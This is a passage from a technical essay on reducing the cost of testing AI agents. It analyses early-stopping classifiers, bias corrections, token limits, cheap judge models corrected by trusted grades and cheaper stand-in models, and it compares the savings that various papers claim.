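Here g is the predicted chance of success and π is the share of past runs that succeeded. If 60% of past runs succeeded and the prediction for the current run has dropped to 20%, the stake is 4 × 1.5 = 6.

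An estimated ratio is not an exact e-process, so the 1-in-20 guarantee no longer holds. When Sadhuka and colleagues relied on a slightly sharper version of that guarantee, the test stopped too many successful runs on four of six datasets. E-valuator therefore sets its threshold from a second group of successful past runs. It records the highest stake each run reached and chooses a threshold that few of them exceeded. Because the highest stake is taken over all of a run's steps, the limit on false stops applies to the whole run.

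Calibration can cost more than the test it is meant to shorten. With the paper's settings, choosing a threshold that keeps the false-stop rate at or below 5% takes at least 116 successful runs. Fitting the regressions takes about another 116, so an agent that passes 60% of its trials needs about 390 completed runs. At the earlier price of $2.79 each, these runs would cost almost $1,100, against $285 for the 102-trial test. The method makes sense for a team that already has graded runs or plans many tests.

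The proof also assumes that successful old and new runs are independent draws from the same distribution. At the very least they must be *exchangeable*, meaning that nobody could tell from the scores which runs are new once they were shuffled together. Updating the agent can easily break this assumption. If the agent now reads more files before its first edit, the verifier may give it poor scores early on, and the test will stop more successful runs than the limit allows.

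### E-valuator's savings

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three other question sets (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). The agents were Aviary and OctoTools, which call tools, and Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned step by step. The verifiers were weak, scoring a successful run higher than a failed one 59% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

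On HotpotQA, with a permitted false-stop rate of 40%, the rules compared as follows:

| Stopping rule | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated stake, theoretical threshold | 84% | 41% |
| Verifier score, calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

E-valuator stayed within the permitted rate on all six datasets and stopped at least as many failing runs as any other rule that stayed within it. But a tester who wants to measure a pass rate can hardly accept losing 31% of the successes.

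On MATH, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens, and the share of correct answers fell from 57% to 49%. That trade is acceptable for someone who wants to save tokens in daily use on attempts that would fail, which is closer to the method's purpose than testing is. In a test, leaving out 16% of the trials at random would save as many tokens without bias and would widen the standard error by only 9%. The 84% covers only the agent's tokens, so any tokens the verifier uses are extra.

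Dividing the score by the share of successes that survive early stopping would correct the bias if that share were known and constant. On MATH it was 86%. If an update changed the agent's behavior so that only 81% survived, the score would drop by almost three points with no change in the agent's ability.

### EarlyEval: predicting the grade

Shi and colleagues built EarlyEval specifically for benchmarks. It uses two classifiers, one to detect signs of success and one to detect signs of failure. After every step, each computes a probability from several hundred features of the run, such as the number of edits, repeated actions, error messages and the wording of recent commands. If the benchmark supplies a reference solution, the features also include how much the agent's work overlaps with it. When either probability reaches a threshold, EarlyEval stops the run and records the predicted result.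 The classifiers are sets of decision trees that take under a millisecond per step, so they add almost nothing to the cost of the run.

Shi and colleagues collected more than 21,000 agent runs and tested each agent with classifiers trained only on other agents' runs on the same benchmark. For Terminal-Bench, they also removed from the training data every run that used the same model as the tested agent, or every run that used the same scaffold. Toolathlon is a set of 108 tasks that require many tools.

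| Benchmark | Runs stopped | Correct predictions among them | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average change in score, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 35% | 95% | 26% | 33% | 1.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, new model | 21% | 89% | 25% | 43% | 2.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, new scaffold | 17% | 84% | 18% | 29% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon | 28% | 97% | 23% | 44% | 0.9 points |

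The abstract reports up to 44.1% fewer input tokens at 89% to 97% accuracy, but the 44.1% comes from Toolathlon alone. The 84% in the third row is derived from the paper's figures for the two classifiers together. Using only the failure classifier raises it to 92% but lowers the saving to 13% of steps. Shi and colleagues chose the thresholds after seeing the results, taking the lowest that kept the change in score to about two points, so scores may well change more on a new benchmark.

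Predictions of failure were much more reliable than predictions of success. On Toolathlon, the success classifier never reached its threshold, and on Terminal-Bench with a new scaffold, it was wrong 31% of the time.

Other methods make more mistakes for similar savings. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports a predictor that stops a run once it is at least 90% confident in its prediction. On one benchmark, it stopped 45% of runs, was right in 84% of those cases, and saved 20% of the steps. On another, it stopped 37% of runs, was right in 90% of those cases, and saved 16% of the steps. In *BAGEN* (2026), the agent's own model predicts whether it can still finish the job. Stopping when it predicted failure saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

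### Why 95% accuracy can hide a three-point drop

Wrong predictions change the measured pass rate by

share of runs wrongly marked as passes − share wrongly marked as failures

On SWE-bench Verified, the success classifier stopped 20.4% of runs and was wrong in 6.1% of those, which adds 1.2 points to the score. The failure classifier stopped 14.4% of runs and was wrong in 3.3% of those, which subtracts 0.5 points. Together they raise the score by about 0.8 points, the average that Shi and colleagues report.

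This bias differs between agents, so it doesn't cancel out in comparisons. The three strongest agents on SWE-bench Verified lost 1.4, 0.4 and 0.2 points, while the average agent gained 0.8, so the best agent's lead over the average shrank by 2.2 points. One likely reason is that the classifiers learned from weaker agents, which would have failed in situations where a strong one recovers.

Consider a comparison of two versions, designed to detect a drop of 3 points with α = 0.05 and β = 0.10. At pass rates near 75% it takes about 3,700 independent trials per version. Suppose the predictions distort one version's score more than the other's:

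| Difference in bias between versions | False-alarm rate, if it looks like a drop | Power, if it hides part of the drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 90% |
| 1 point | 25% | 62% |
| 2.2 points | 69% | 19% |

Extra trials make false alarms even more likely, because they make the artificial drop easier to detect.

Two versions of one agent are probably more alike than two different models, so their biases may differ by less than 2.2 points, but Shi and colleagues did not test this. They found that the ranking of agents barely changed, with a correlation of 0.991 on SWE-bench Verified, but a ranking of 16 different models depends mostly on gaps much wider than three points. They recommend EarlyEval for quick comparisons during development and full runs for final scores. *DynSTEER* (2026), which proposes a competing method, objects that EarlyEval's classifiers can't explain why a run fails, which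 is a drawback for debugging even during development.

### Finishing a random share of the stopped runs

A tester can remove the bias by letting some of the stopped runs continue. Whenever a classifier would stop a run, the tester finishes it anyway with probability q, chosen beforehand. The run's score is then

- prediction + (result − prediction)/q, if the tester finishes the run
- the prediction alone, if not

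Suppose q is 0.5 and the classifier predicts failure (0) for a run that would have passed (1). Half the time the tester finishes the run and the score is 0 + 1/0.5 = 2, and the rest of the time the score is 0. The average is 1, which is correct, and it stays correct however bad the classifier is, for the same reason as the corrections in poker and FAQ. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) describes stopped runs as *censored* observations, a term from medical statistics for outcomes that are unknown because observation ended too early, and argues that an evaluation has to account for them explicitly.

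The correction makes the scores more variable. Per run, it adds a variance of

share of runs stopped × error rate × (1/q − 1)

On SWE-bench Verified the first two factors multiply to 0.348 × 0.05 = 0.0174. The variance of an ordinary pass-or-fail result is 0.197 at a typical pass rate of 73%. Compared with running every trial to the end, the same precision then costs:

| Share of stopped runs finished | Trials needed | Steps per trial | Total steps |
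|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.79 | 0.77 | 1.37 |
| 25% | 1.26 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 1.09 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Finishing about half of the runs that would otherwise be stopped works best, saving 5% of the steps or 9% of the input tokens, compared with 26% and 33% for the uncorrected method. Finishing only a tenth is less efficient than stopping none, because each mistake found in those runs counts ten times. If only a fixed set of tasks matters to the developers, the ordinary variance is smaller, so the correction cancels even more of the saving.

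Better predictions preserve more of it. With Toolathlon's figures and a pass rate between 20% and 80%, finishing a quarter of the stopped runs still saves 21% to 26% of the input tokens. The money saved would be less, since most of those tokens are probably cached. A tester could also finish more of the runs where the classifier was least certain, as long as q is fixed before the result is known and is never zero.

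In November 2026, Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, showed how to estimate an agent's share of correct decisions when nobody can grade any of them. Their example is an agent that changes live software, where only noisy experiments show whether a change helped. For each decision they compute an *e-value*, a number that averages at most 1 if the decision was correct and tends to be large if it was wrong. In the simplest case, each decision contributes

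1 − w × (e − 1), or 0 if this is negative

where e is the e-value and w a weight chosen beforehand. With w = 0.25, a decision with an e-value of 1 counts fully and one with an e-value of 5 doesn't count at all. Correct decisions contribute at least 1 on average and wrong ones never less than 0, so the average contribution is, in expectation, no lower than the true share of correct decisions. A second e-value for each decision, which tests whether it was wrong, gives a lower bound.

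The method rates decisions within a run, and Cho and colleagues used it to compare how well Claude Opus and Claude Haiku sped up a Python package. In principle, it could also bound the share of successful runs by using E-valuator's stakes as the e-values. But those stakes are estimates and may average more than 1 for successful runs, which would invalidate the bound. A tester who can grade finished runs will learn more by finishing a random share of them.

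### A token limit changes the question

The simplest way to shorten runs is to give each one the same token limit and count it as a failure if it has not succeeded before reaching it. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) distinguishes such a fixed limit from stopping a run based on how well it seems to be going. A fixed limit involves no predictions, so the score correctly estimates how often the agent succeeds within that budget. This rate may be far below the agent's success rate with a larger budget.

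McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the difference at the UK AI Security Institute. They gave six models much larger budgets than published tests usually allow:

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
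| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (bugs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The models could also submit several answers, and the best one counted. In half the runs, they received feedback on whether each answer was right, which raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 to 15.5 points. Some of the gain therefore comes from extra attempts.

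Tight limits may still lower scores on the two software benchmarks, even though the gains there were small. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25%. On the institute's own hacking exercises, about 8% of tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

A token limit affects long tasks most. AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, across 289 software and hacking tasks. This minimum grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb rises faster: thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. A typical run needs more than the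 minimum. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

A token limit can therefore change an agent's apparent ability by a large factor. In AISI's hacking tests, the length of task that the newest models complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from the higher limit than older ones, so a low limit makes progress look slower.

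Limits can also mislead a developer who compares two versions of an agent. Suppose an update makes the agent check its work more carefully, which lengthens its runs but raises its pass rate without a limit from 90% to 93%. Under a tight limit, the old version might pass 85% of its trials and the new one only 80%, because more of the new version's runs are cut off. The developer would conclude that the update made the agent worse, which is correct only if the released product has the same limit.

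Agents also differ in how much of their budget they use. In *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 tended to stop early. They ranked sixth and seventh by progress per unit of budget allowed, but first and second by progress per unit of time worked. The paper therefore recommends reporting how much of the budget each agent used alongside its score.

To choose a token limit, a developer can run a pilot with a high limit and record how many tokens each run has used when it succeeds. As long as the agent doesn't know its limit, those runs show what the score would have been under every lower limit. If the score nearly stops rising beyond some limit, as it does on SWE-Bench Pro above 16 million tokens, the developer can use that limit with almost no loss in score. The pilot should include the longest tasks, and the developer should repeat it after a major update to the agent,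 because the new version may need more tokens to succeed.

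## Cheaper judges and stand-in models, corrected by a few trusted results

Stopping runs early lowers the cost of running an agent but not the cost of grading it, which is sometimes larger. For the paper-replication benchmark mentioned earlier, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, compared several judge models. To grade one attempt against hundreds of criteria, a judge reads about 50 million tokens and writes 2 million, while a human expert would need tens of hours. At OpenAI's prices of 21 March 2025, and with about $400 in model calls for the attempt itself (a 12-hour run by o1), the judges compared as follows:

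| Judge model | Cost of grading one attempt | Accuracy against human graders | Grading's share of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.63 | 2% |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 | 14% |
| o1-mini | $72 | 0.81 | 15% |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.74 | 23% |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 | 67% |

Replacing o1 with o3-mini as the judge cuts the bill from $1,230 to $466 per attempt and lowers accuracy by one point. Even a free judge could then save only another 14%. GPT-4o-mini would save 12%, but its accuracy is 0.63, not far above the 0.48 from random guessing. For all 20 papers, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the total at about $9,500, including $1,320 for grading with o3-mini.

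A judge's errors don't cancel out just because there are hundreds of criteria. Suppose a judge is wrong 17% of the time on both met and unmet criteria. An attempt that meets 24% of the criteria will then score about 33%, because the judge wrongly passes more unmet criteria than it wrongly fails met ones.

### What a judge's errors do to a test

A judge's *sensitivity*, s, is the share of successful runs that it passes. Its *specificity*, t, is the share of failed runs that it fails. An agent with pass rate p then appears to have

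apparent pass rate = s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p)

A true gap of δ between two agents shrinks to (s + t − 1) × δ. With s and t both at 0.9, a 10-point gap becomes an 8-point gap. The apparent pass rates are also closer to 50%, where results vary more. For the usual test of 0.90 against 0.80, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the effect on the number of trials is large:

| Judge's accuracy (s = t) | 0.90 appears as | 0.80 appears as | Trials needed |
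|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 102 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 153 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 223 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 484 |

A cheap judge can therefore make the whole test more expensive. In the earlier example, each run cost $2.68 and grading it cost another $0.11. If that judge is right 90% of the time, the test costs $622. With a perfect judge, the test would need only 102 runs, so it would cost less at any price up to about $3.40 per grade, some 30 times the cheap judge's price.

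These trial counts apply only if the tester knows s and t and adjusts the thresholds to match. If the tester keeps the original rule of failing any agent with 86 or fewer passes out of 102, an agent with a true pass rate of 0.90 will fail about three quarters of the time.

Bhardwaj lists judge errors among the limitations of AgentAssay, but gives the apparent pass rate as the agent's accuracy multiplied by the judge's. This leaves out failed runs that the judge passes by mistake. With a judge accuracy of 0.9, the resulting error is small for an agent at 0.90 (0.81 instead of 0.82) but larger for an agent at 0.20 (0.18 instead of 0.26). The formula also implies that a 10-point gap between agents will appear as 9 points, when it will appear as 8, so a tester who relied on it would plan 185 trials when 223 are needed. Bhardwaj recommends using programs as judges where possible, and otherwise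 averaging several verdicts from a judge model. Averaging removes random errors but not a mistake that the judge makes every time.

A judge's error rates can also change with the agent. Suppose an update leaves the agent's ability at 0.90 but changes how it writes its reports, and the judge now rejects 15% of successful runs instead of 10%. The apparent pass rate drops by 4.5 points.

### Regrading a random sample

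The remedy is to let the cheap judge grade every run and have a trusted judge grade a random sample of the same runs. The trusted judge is the one whose verdict the evaluation is meant to report, such as a human expert. The estimate is

average cheap grade over all N runs + average of (trusted grade − cheap grade) over the n regraded runs

Suppose the cheap judge passes 246 of 300 runs, or 82%. The tester picks 50 of those 300 runs at random for the trusted judge to grade too. The trusted judge passes 45 of the 50 and the cheap judge passes 41, a difference of 8 percentage points. Adding this difference to 82% gives a corrected pass rate of 90%. Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference*. The cheap judge's errors don't bias the result as long as the tester picks the regraded runs at random. When comparing two versions of an agent, the tester has to regrade a sample from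 each, because the cheap judge's errors may differ between them.

A *trusted* grade is just one that the tester has chosen to accept. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, humans scored 15 of 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against those humans supplied the reference scores for the other 39. Correcting a cheaper judge with such scores would move its average closer to the calibrated model's and carry over any errors the calibration had missed.

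*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, with separate rates for different kinds of output if necessary. The simplest such calculation solves the earlier formula for p. With an apparent rate of 0.82 and s = t = 0.9, it gives (0.82 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.90. The answer is sensitive to small errors in s. A tester who believed s was 0.85 would get 0.96.

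### How many trusted grades it saves

Simply adding the average difference between trusted and cheap grades to the cheap judge's average can be worse than ignoring the cheap judge. For an agent with a success rate of 0.90, trusted grades have a variance of 0.090. If the cheap judge is right 90% of the time, the difference between the two grades has a variance of 0.094. Fifty trusted grades alone then give a more precise estimate than the same 50 combined this way with any number of cheap ones.

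Giving the cheap grades less weight solves this. The tester multiplies each cheap grade by a factor λ, both in the overall average and in the differences. In this example the best λ is about 0.49. With the best λ, the variance of the estimate is

V × [ (1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N ]

where V is the variance of the trusted grades and ρ is the correlation between cheap and trusted grades. If cheap grades and runs were free, N could grow without limit and only the first term would remain. The same precision would then take 1/(1 − ρ²) times fewer trusted grades. That is the most the method can achieve, and for ρ = 0.8 it is a factor of 2.8.

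When the agent's pass rate is 0.90, a judge must be right about 96% of the time to reach a correlation of 0.8. The judge that is right 90% of the time has a correlation of only 0.62, because failures are rare and many of the runs it rejects are successes. It can save at most 39% of the trusted grades.

For agents there is a further cost, since every cheap grade needs a run to grade. With perfect cheap grades, N runs would give a variance of V/N, so the corrected test always needs more runs than the 102 it replaces. The method buys fewer trusted grades with extra runs. At ρ = 0.8, a run price of $2.68 and a cheap grade of $0.11, the best mixtures are:

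| Price of a trusted grade | Trusted grades for all 102 runs | Best mixture | Its cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $477 | 107 runs, 95 trusted grades | $489 | none |
| $10 | $1,293 | 158 runs, 63 trusted grades | $1,071 | 17% |
| $50 | $5,373 | 273 runs, 49 trusted grades | $3,212 | 40% |
| $250 | $25,773 | 529 runs, 42 trusted grades | $11,976 | 54% |

The correction is worthwhile when the trusted judge is a person who costs far more than the run, but not when it is just a somewhat larger model. The formula also understates the uncertainty in the error rates when there are so few trusted grades. At a pass rate of 0.90, a sample of 49 runs contains about five failures, and the tester has to estimate both λ and the correction from that sample.

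### When the judge is no better than the agent

Developers of a leading model often have no stronger model to grade it with. In that case, using a judge model can at most halve the number of trusted grades needed, according to *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025).

For pass-or-fail grades, the variance formula leads to the same limit if the cheap judge's grades are positively correlated with the trusted judge's and the two agree no more often than the agent passes its tasks. If the agent's pass rate is p, the highest possible ρ² is then (2p − 1)/(2p), which a judge reaches if all its mistakes are rejections of good runs. The maximum gain, 1/(1 − ρ²), is therefore 2p. For an agent with a pass rate of 0.90, the gain is at most 1.8, a saving of 44%. For one at 0.60, it is at most 1.2, a saving of 17%. Even these figures assume unlimited free runs and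 cheap grades.

The condition is plausible when the judge has to solve the task itself to know whether the answer is right, and less plausible when it has a reference solution or a detailed list of criteria. On PaperBench, o3-mini graded 83% of criteria correctly but scored under 10% as an agent. Whether the limit applies therefore depends on how much easier it is to check the work than to do it. A tester can find out whether it applies by comparing the two judges on a few dozen runs.

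### Dividing a budget between two judges

How many runs should the trusted judge grade? Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share for the version without λ:

share = √[ (cheap price / trusted price) × M / (V − M) ]

M is the average squared difference between the two grades. For pass-or-fail grades, this is the fraction of runs on which they disagree. If M is close to V or larger, the best share is 100% and the cheap judge is useless. For an agent that passes 90% of runs, V is 0.09, which rules out any judge that is wrong in 9% of runs or more.

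Angelopoulos and colleagues count only the price of the grades, which is right for answers that already exist. For an agent the cheap price has to include the run. Take a cheap judge at $0.11 that is right 95.6% of the time, which corresponds to ρ = 0.8, and an expert at $50. Using the grading prices alone, the formula sends about 5% of runs to the expert. With the run included it sends 23%. The difference matters a great deal: at equal precision, the 23% share costs 28% less than having the expert grade every run, while the 5% share costs 8% *more*. The tester would be paying for hundreds of extra runs to avoid a handful of expert grades. (Adding the best λ raises the saving from 28% to the 40% in the table above.)

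If the cheap judge's confidence reliably predicts its errors, it is better to send uncertain runs to the expert more often. The best probability of sending a run to the expert is proportional to the judge's typical error on similar runs, capped at 1. If the judge gives a run a 50% chance of being a success, its typical error is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. At 98% it is 0.14, so the uncertain run should be about 3.6 times as likely to go to the expert. Dividing each correction by the probability that its run was sent to the expert keeps the estimate unbiased, as in Factorized Active Querying.

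Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on comparisons between answers from GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Their cheap rater was Gemma-3 4B, a small model they had trained to predict the trusted ratings. Estimating GPT-4's win rate to within about 5 points took roughly 40% of the budget needed with trusted ratings alone. However, the trusted rating was the majority of ten votes by Gemini 1.5 Flash, so this saving comes from using one language model to predict another's ratings. In a second data set, humans had labeled whether a source document supported an answer. Combining their labels with the cheap model's ratings also beat using human labels alone, but choosing doubtful cases for human labeling added little to choosing at random, because the cheap model's confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes.

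Both data sets consist of single answers, and the researchers assumed they had plenty of them. They also had to know M, V and the judge's reliability in advance. In the Claude comparison, they took these values from other pairs of models. When they had no such data, they had the trusted rater grade the first 200 examples, and the gains were smaller. That is nearly twice as many trusted grades as the whole 102-trial test needs, so for a test of that size, only a team with graded runs from earlier versions can use the method.

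### Several judges for one run

A tester may have more than two judges to choose from, with different prices and weaknesses. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Heterogeneous LLMs* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to settle a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a run succeeded, by asking several models in turn. The method works like Wald's test, except that the tester also chooses which model to ask next. The tester stops when either "success" or "failure" is probable enough.

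Each model has two *information rates*, the average evidence from one answer when the run succeeded and when it failed. These can differ widely. A strict judge might pass 60% of successful runs and only 1% of failed ones, so its approval is strong evidence of success. One answer from it provides an average of 2.09 units of evidence if the run succeeded and 0.86 if it failed. For a lenient judge that passes 99% of successful runs and 40% of failed ones, the two rates are swapped. Starting from even odds, reaching 99% certainty takes 4.6 units, so confirming a successful run takes about two answers from the strict judge or five from the lenient one.

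Dividing a model's price by its information rate gives the cost of a unit of evidence. If waiting time doesn't matter, the best policy for very low error rates uses at most two models, however many are available. At each step, the tester queries the model that can most cheaply confirm the outcome the evidence so far points to, whether success or failure. In the example, if the two judges have equal prices, the tester uses the strict judge for promising runs and the lenient one for doubtful runs. Li and colleagues prove that as the permitted error shrinks, the cost of this policy exceeds the theoretical minimum by no more than a fixed amount. With a penalty for waiting, two models are still enough, but slow ones become less attractive.

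The proof assumes that answers are independent given the truth. Judges of agent runs probably violate this badly. If a model overlooks a subtle error in a patch once, it will probably overlook it again. If a judge is right 80% of the time and always repeats its verdict on a given run, four identical answers would raise the calculated certainty above 99%, but the verdict would still be wrong 20% of the time. Models from different developers may share fewer mistakes, but a tester has to measure that on runs with trusted grades.

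The policy also requires the models' accuracies to be known, and it judges one run at a time. To measure a pass rate, a tester would have to repeat the policy for every run or use it as a cheaper substitute for an expert when regrading the sample. In the second case, any errors the models share would carry over into the corrected pass rate.

### Running a cheaper model in the agent's place

AgentAssay applies the idea of a cheap substitute to the agent itself. The tester runs many trials with a cheap model in the same scaffold and a few with the expensive model that the developers intend to release. Engineers call this a *multi-fidelity* method, after the practice of combining a few detailed simulations with many rough ones. Bhardwaj gives the cost, relative to running only the expensive model, as

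1 − ρ² + ρ² × (cheap price / expensive price)

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' behaviour. If the cheap model costs a tenth as much, this becomes 1 − 0.9ρ². A correlation of 0.8 would cut the cost 2.4-fold and one of 0.9 would cut it 3.7-fold.

The formula is too optimistic. In the appendix, Bhardwaj derives a different one, with the square root of the price ratio, which gives 1 − 0.9ρ² only if the cheap model costs a *hundredth* as much. Neither is the minimum for the variance formula in the same appendix, which is equivalent to the one for cheap judges. Minimising the cost for a given variance gives

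( √(1 − ρ²) + ρ × √(cheap price / expensive price) )²

| Correlation | Saving according to 1 − 0.9ρ² | Actual saving, cheap model at 1/10 of the price | Actual saving, cheap model at 1/100 of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 32% | 2% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 58% | 27% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 48% | 72% |

At a correlation of 0.6, the lowest for which Bhardwaj recommends the method, a stand-in at a tenth of the price saves almost nothing.

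PaperBench's Code-Dev version is another kind of stand-in, which has the same agent write the code for a replication but skips running it. Starace and colleagues expect this to halve the $400 cost of an attempt, and it reduces the cost of grading to $10. For o1, the Code-Dev score correlates at 0.48 with the full score. By the formula, a stand-in with that correlation saves money only if it costs less than 7% as much as the full attempt. Code-Dev costs about 45% as much, so it is useful as a rough check but not for estimating the full score more cheaply.

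### What the correlation has to measure

The formula holds only if ρ is the correlation between the quantities being tested. For a pass rate, that means the correlation between the two models' passes and failures on the same tasks. Bhardwaj instead averages the correlations between the components of the models' behavioural fingerprints, and these fingerprints can match even when only one model gets the right answer.

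Even the right correlation exists only across tasks, because two models that separately attempt the same task share its difficulty but sample their words independently. In repeated runs of a single task, difficulty is constant, so the correlation is zero and the stand-in saves no tokens. AgentAssay tests each task separately, yet Bhardwaj's worked example uses ρ = 0.82 for every task.

The correlation between a stand-in model and the expensive agent across many tasks is limited by how much the tasks differ. A second copy of the expensive agent would have a correlation of 0.89 with the first on the steady benchmark described at the beginning, where most of the variance comes from the tasks, and 0.11 on the flaky one. A cheaper model's correlation will usually be lower than a copy's. A developer who cares only about a fixed set of tasks gains nothing from a stand-in on either benchmark, because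 the remaining variance comes from chance differences between runs.

### A fault that only the expensive model has

Suppose a provider updates the expensive model and it begins to make malformed tool calls, while the cheap model works as before. Whether the test detects the fault depends on how the tester combines the two models' results.

In the paper, Bhardwaj calculates a p-value for each model and adds their logarithms, with weight ρ for the cheap model and 1 − ρ for the expensive one. At ρ = 0.8, the cheap model gets four times as much weight as the expensive model, which is the one customers will use. If the cheap model shows no change and has a p-value of 0.5, the combined test reports a regression at the 5% level only if the expensive model's p-value is below one in a billion. Bhardwaj notes that the software combines the results differently, but any rule that gives the cheap model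 most of the weight has the same weakness. Bhardwaj also argues that as ρ approaches 1, the cost of a check falls to that of analysing stored runs. By then nobody is running the expensive model, so the test can't detect a regression that only the expensive model has.

Using the cheap runs only as a correction is much safer. The tester averages the expensive model's results and adjusts them for whether the sampled tasks were unusually easy or hard for the cheap model. This adjustment averages zero even when a fault makes the expensive model worse, so the estimate still falls, on average, by the full drop in performance. The estimate does become less precise if the fault weakens the correlation ρ between the two models' results. With ρ = 0.8 and a cheap model that costs a tenth as much per run, 53 expensive runs and 221 cheap ones replace the 102-trial test. If the fault causes failures on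 tasks that the cheap model still passes, ρ might drop to 0.6, and the same runs would be only as precise as about 73 trials.

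## Comparing the savings fairly

Developers who want to cut their testing bill will find savings of anywhere from 33% to 100% on offer. Here are the headline figures for six of the methods, with what each one refers to:

| Headline saving | Question answered | Baseline | Guarantee | Unit saved | Costs left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78–100% (AgentAssay, Bhardwaj) | Has the new version changed? | 100 trials, where 22 would have done | Stated α and β, but no known change to test them on | Trials | Stored runs, including those of the new version |
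| 74-fold (AV-AIVAT, Li and colleagues) | What does a poker agent win per hand, within 1 big blind? | Uncorrected scores, same stopping rule | 95% interval, for large samples only | Hands | Building the value function |
| 57–97% (optstop, Pilditch) | What is the score on these tasks? | 2,000 planned trials | Width of the interval | Trials | Trials still under way at the stop |
| 44–70% (task filter, Ndzomga) | How do agents rank? | Every task | None | Tasks | Full runs of earlier agents |
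| Up to 5-fold (FAQ, Wu and colleagues) | What is the score on a fixed set of questions? | Uniform random sampling | 95% interval, for large samples and a preset size | Questions | Earlier models' answers |
| 33% (EarlyEval on SWE-bench Verified, Shi and colleagues) | What would the score be if every run finished? | Every run finished | None | Input tokens | Full runs of earlier agents |

If this table were sorted by size of saving, AgentAssay would come first with 100%, for a check that ran no new trials. AV-AIVAT would come second, since its 74-fold saving is 98.6%. But that figure depends on the statistical guarantee. With the same agents, hands and correction, using an interval that is exact at every sample size reduces the saving to 1.37-fold, or 27%, which would put AV-AIVAT last.

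Multiplying the savings is no better. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks with ten planned runs of each. The result never varies on 80 tasks, and the agent succeeds half the time on the other 20. Stopping at a chosen precision cuts the 1,000 runs to 250, a fourfold saving. Keeping only the 20 uncertain tasks cuts them to 200, a fivefold saving. Multiplying the two gives a twentyfold saving, or 50 runs. But a run of an uncertain task has five times the variance of the average run, so reaching the same precision on those 20 tasks takes 1,250 runs. Both methods save by skipping the 80 predictable tasks, so their savings overlap.

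Bhardwaj gets a combined saving of 5- to 20-fold by multiplying five assumed ranges, but the middle values of those ranges multiply to 43-fold and the cautious values to about 8-fold. Bhardwaj also concedes that the techniques interact.

Some savings multiply. If a sequential test halves the number of trials and a provider cuts its prices by 30%, the bill falls by 65%, because the price has no effect on the results.

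### What an equal-power comparison requires

A saving compares two bills, and it measures efficiency only if the two tests do the same job. The sample-size formula shows how easy it is to save by doing less. The fixed-sample test of 0.90 against 0.80 takes 102 trials. Accepting a miss rate of 20% instead of 10% brings that down to 69. Looking for a drop of 15 points instead of 10 as well brings it down to 33. That is a saving of two thirds with no improvement in method, so a fair comparison has to meet several conditions:

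- Both tests measure the same quantity. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), 15 tasks per benchmark gave a ranking that correlated at 0.93 with the full one and cost 82% less, but this doesn't establish that the full ranking is right. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) asks something else entirely: whether the agent a buyer picks really fits the budget, and whether the best affordable one is measurably more accurate. A subset can do well on the first question and badly on the second. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) likewise notes that the same share of a benchmark can support a decision, give unreliable intervals or miss the wrong groups of tasks.
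- Both have the same α, β and δ. The actual error rates have to match, and these can differ from the stated ones.
- The baseline is the best fixed design for the question. AgentAssay's 100 trials and optstop's 2,000 were both far more than their questions needed. Simple baselines can also be hard to beat, as uniform sampling sometimes was for the adaptive rules of Hsu and Shekhar.
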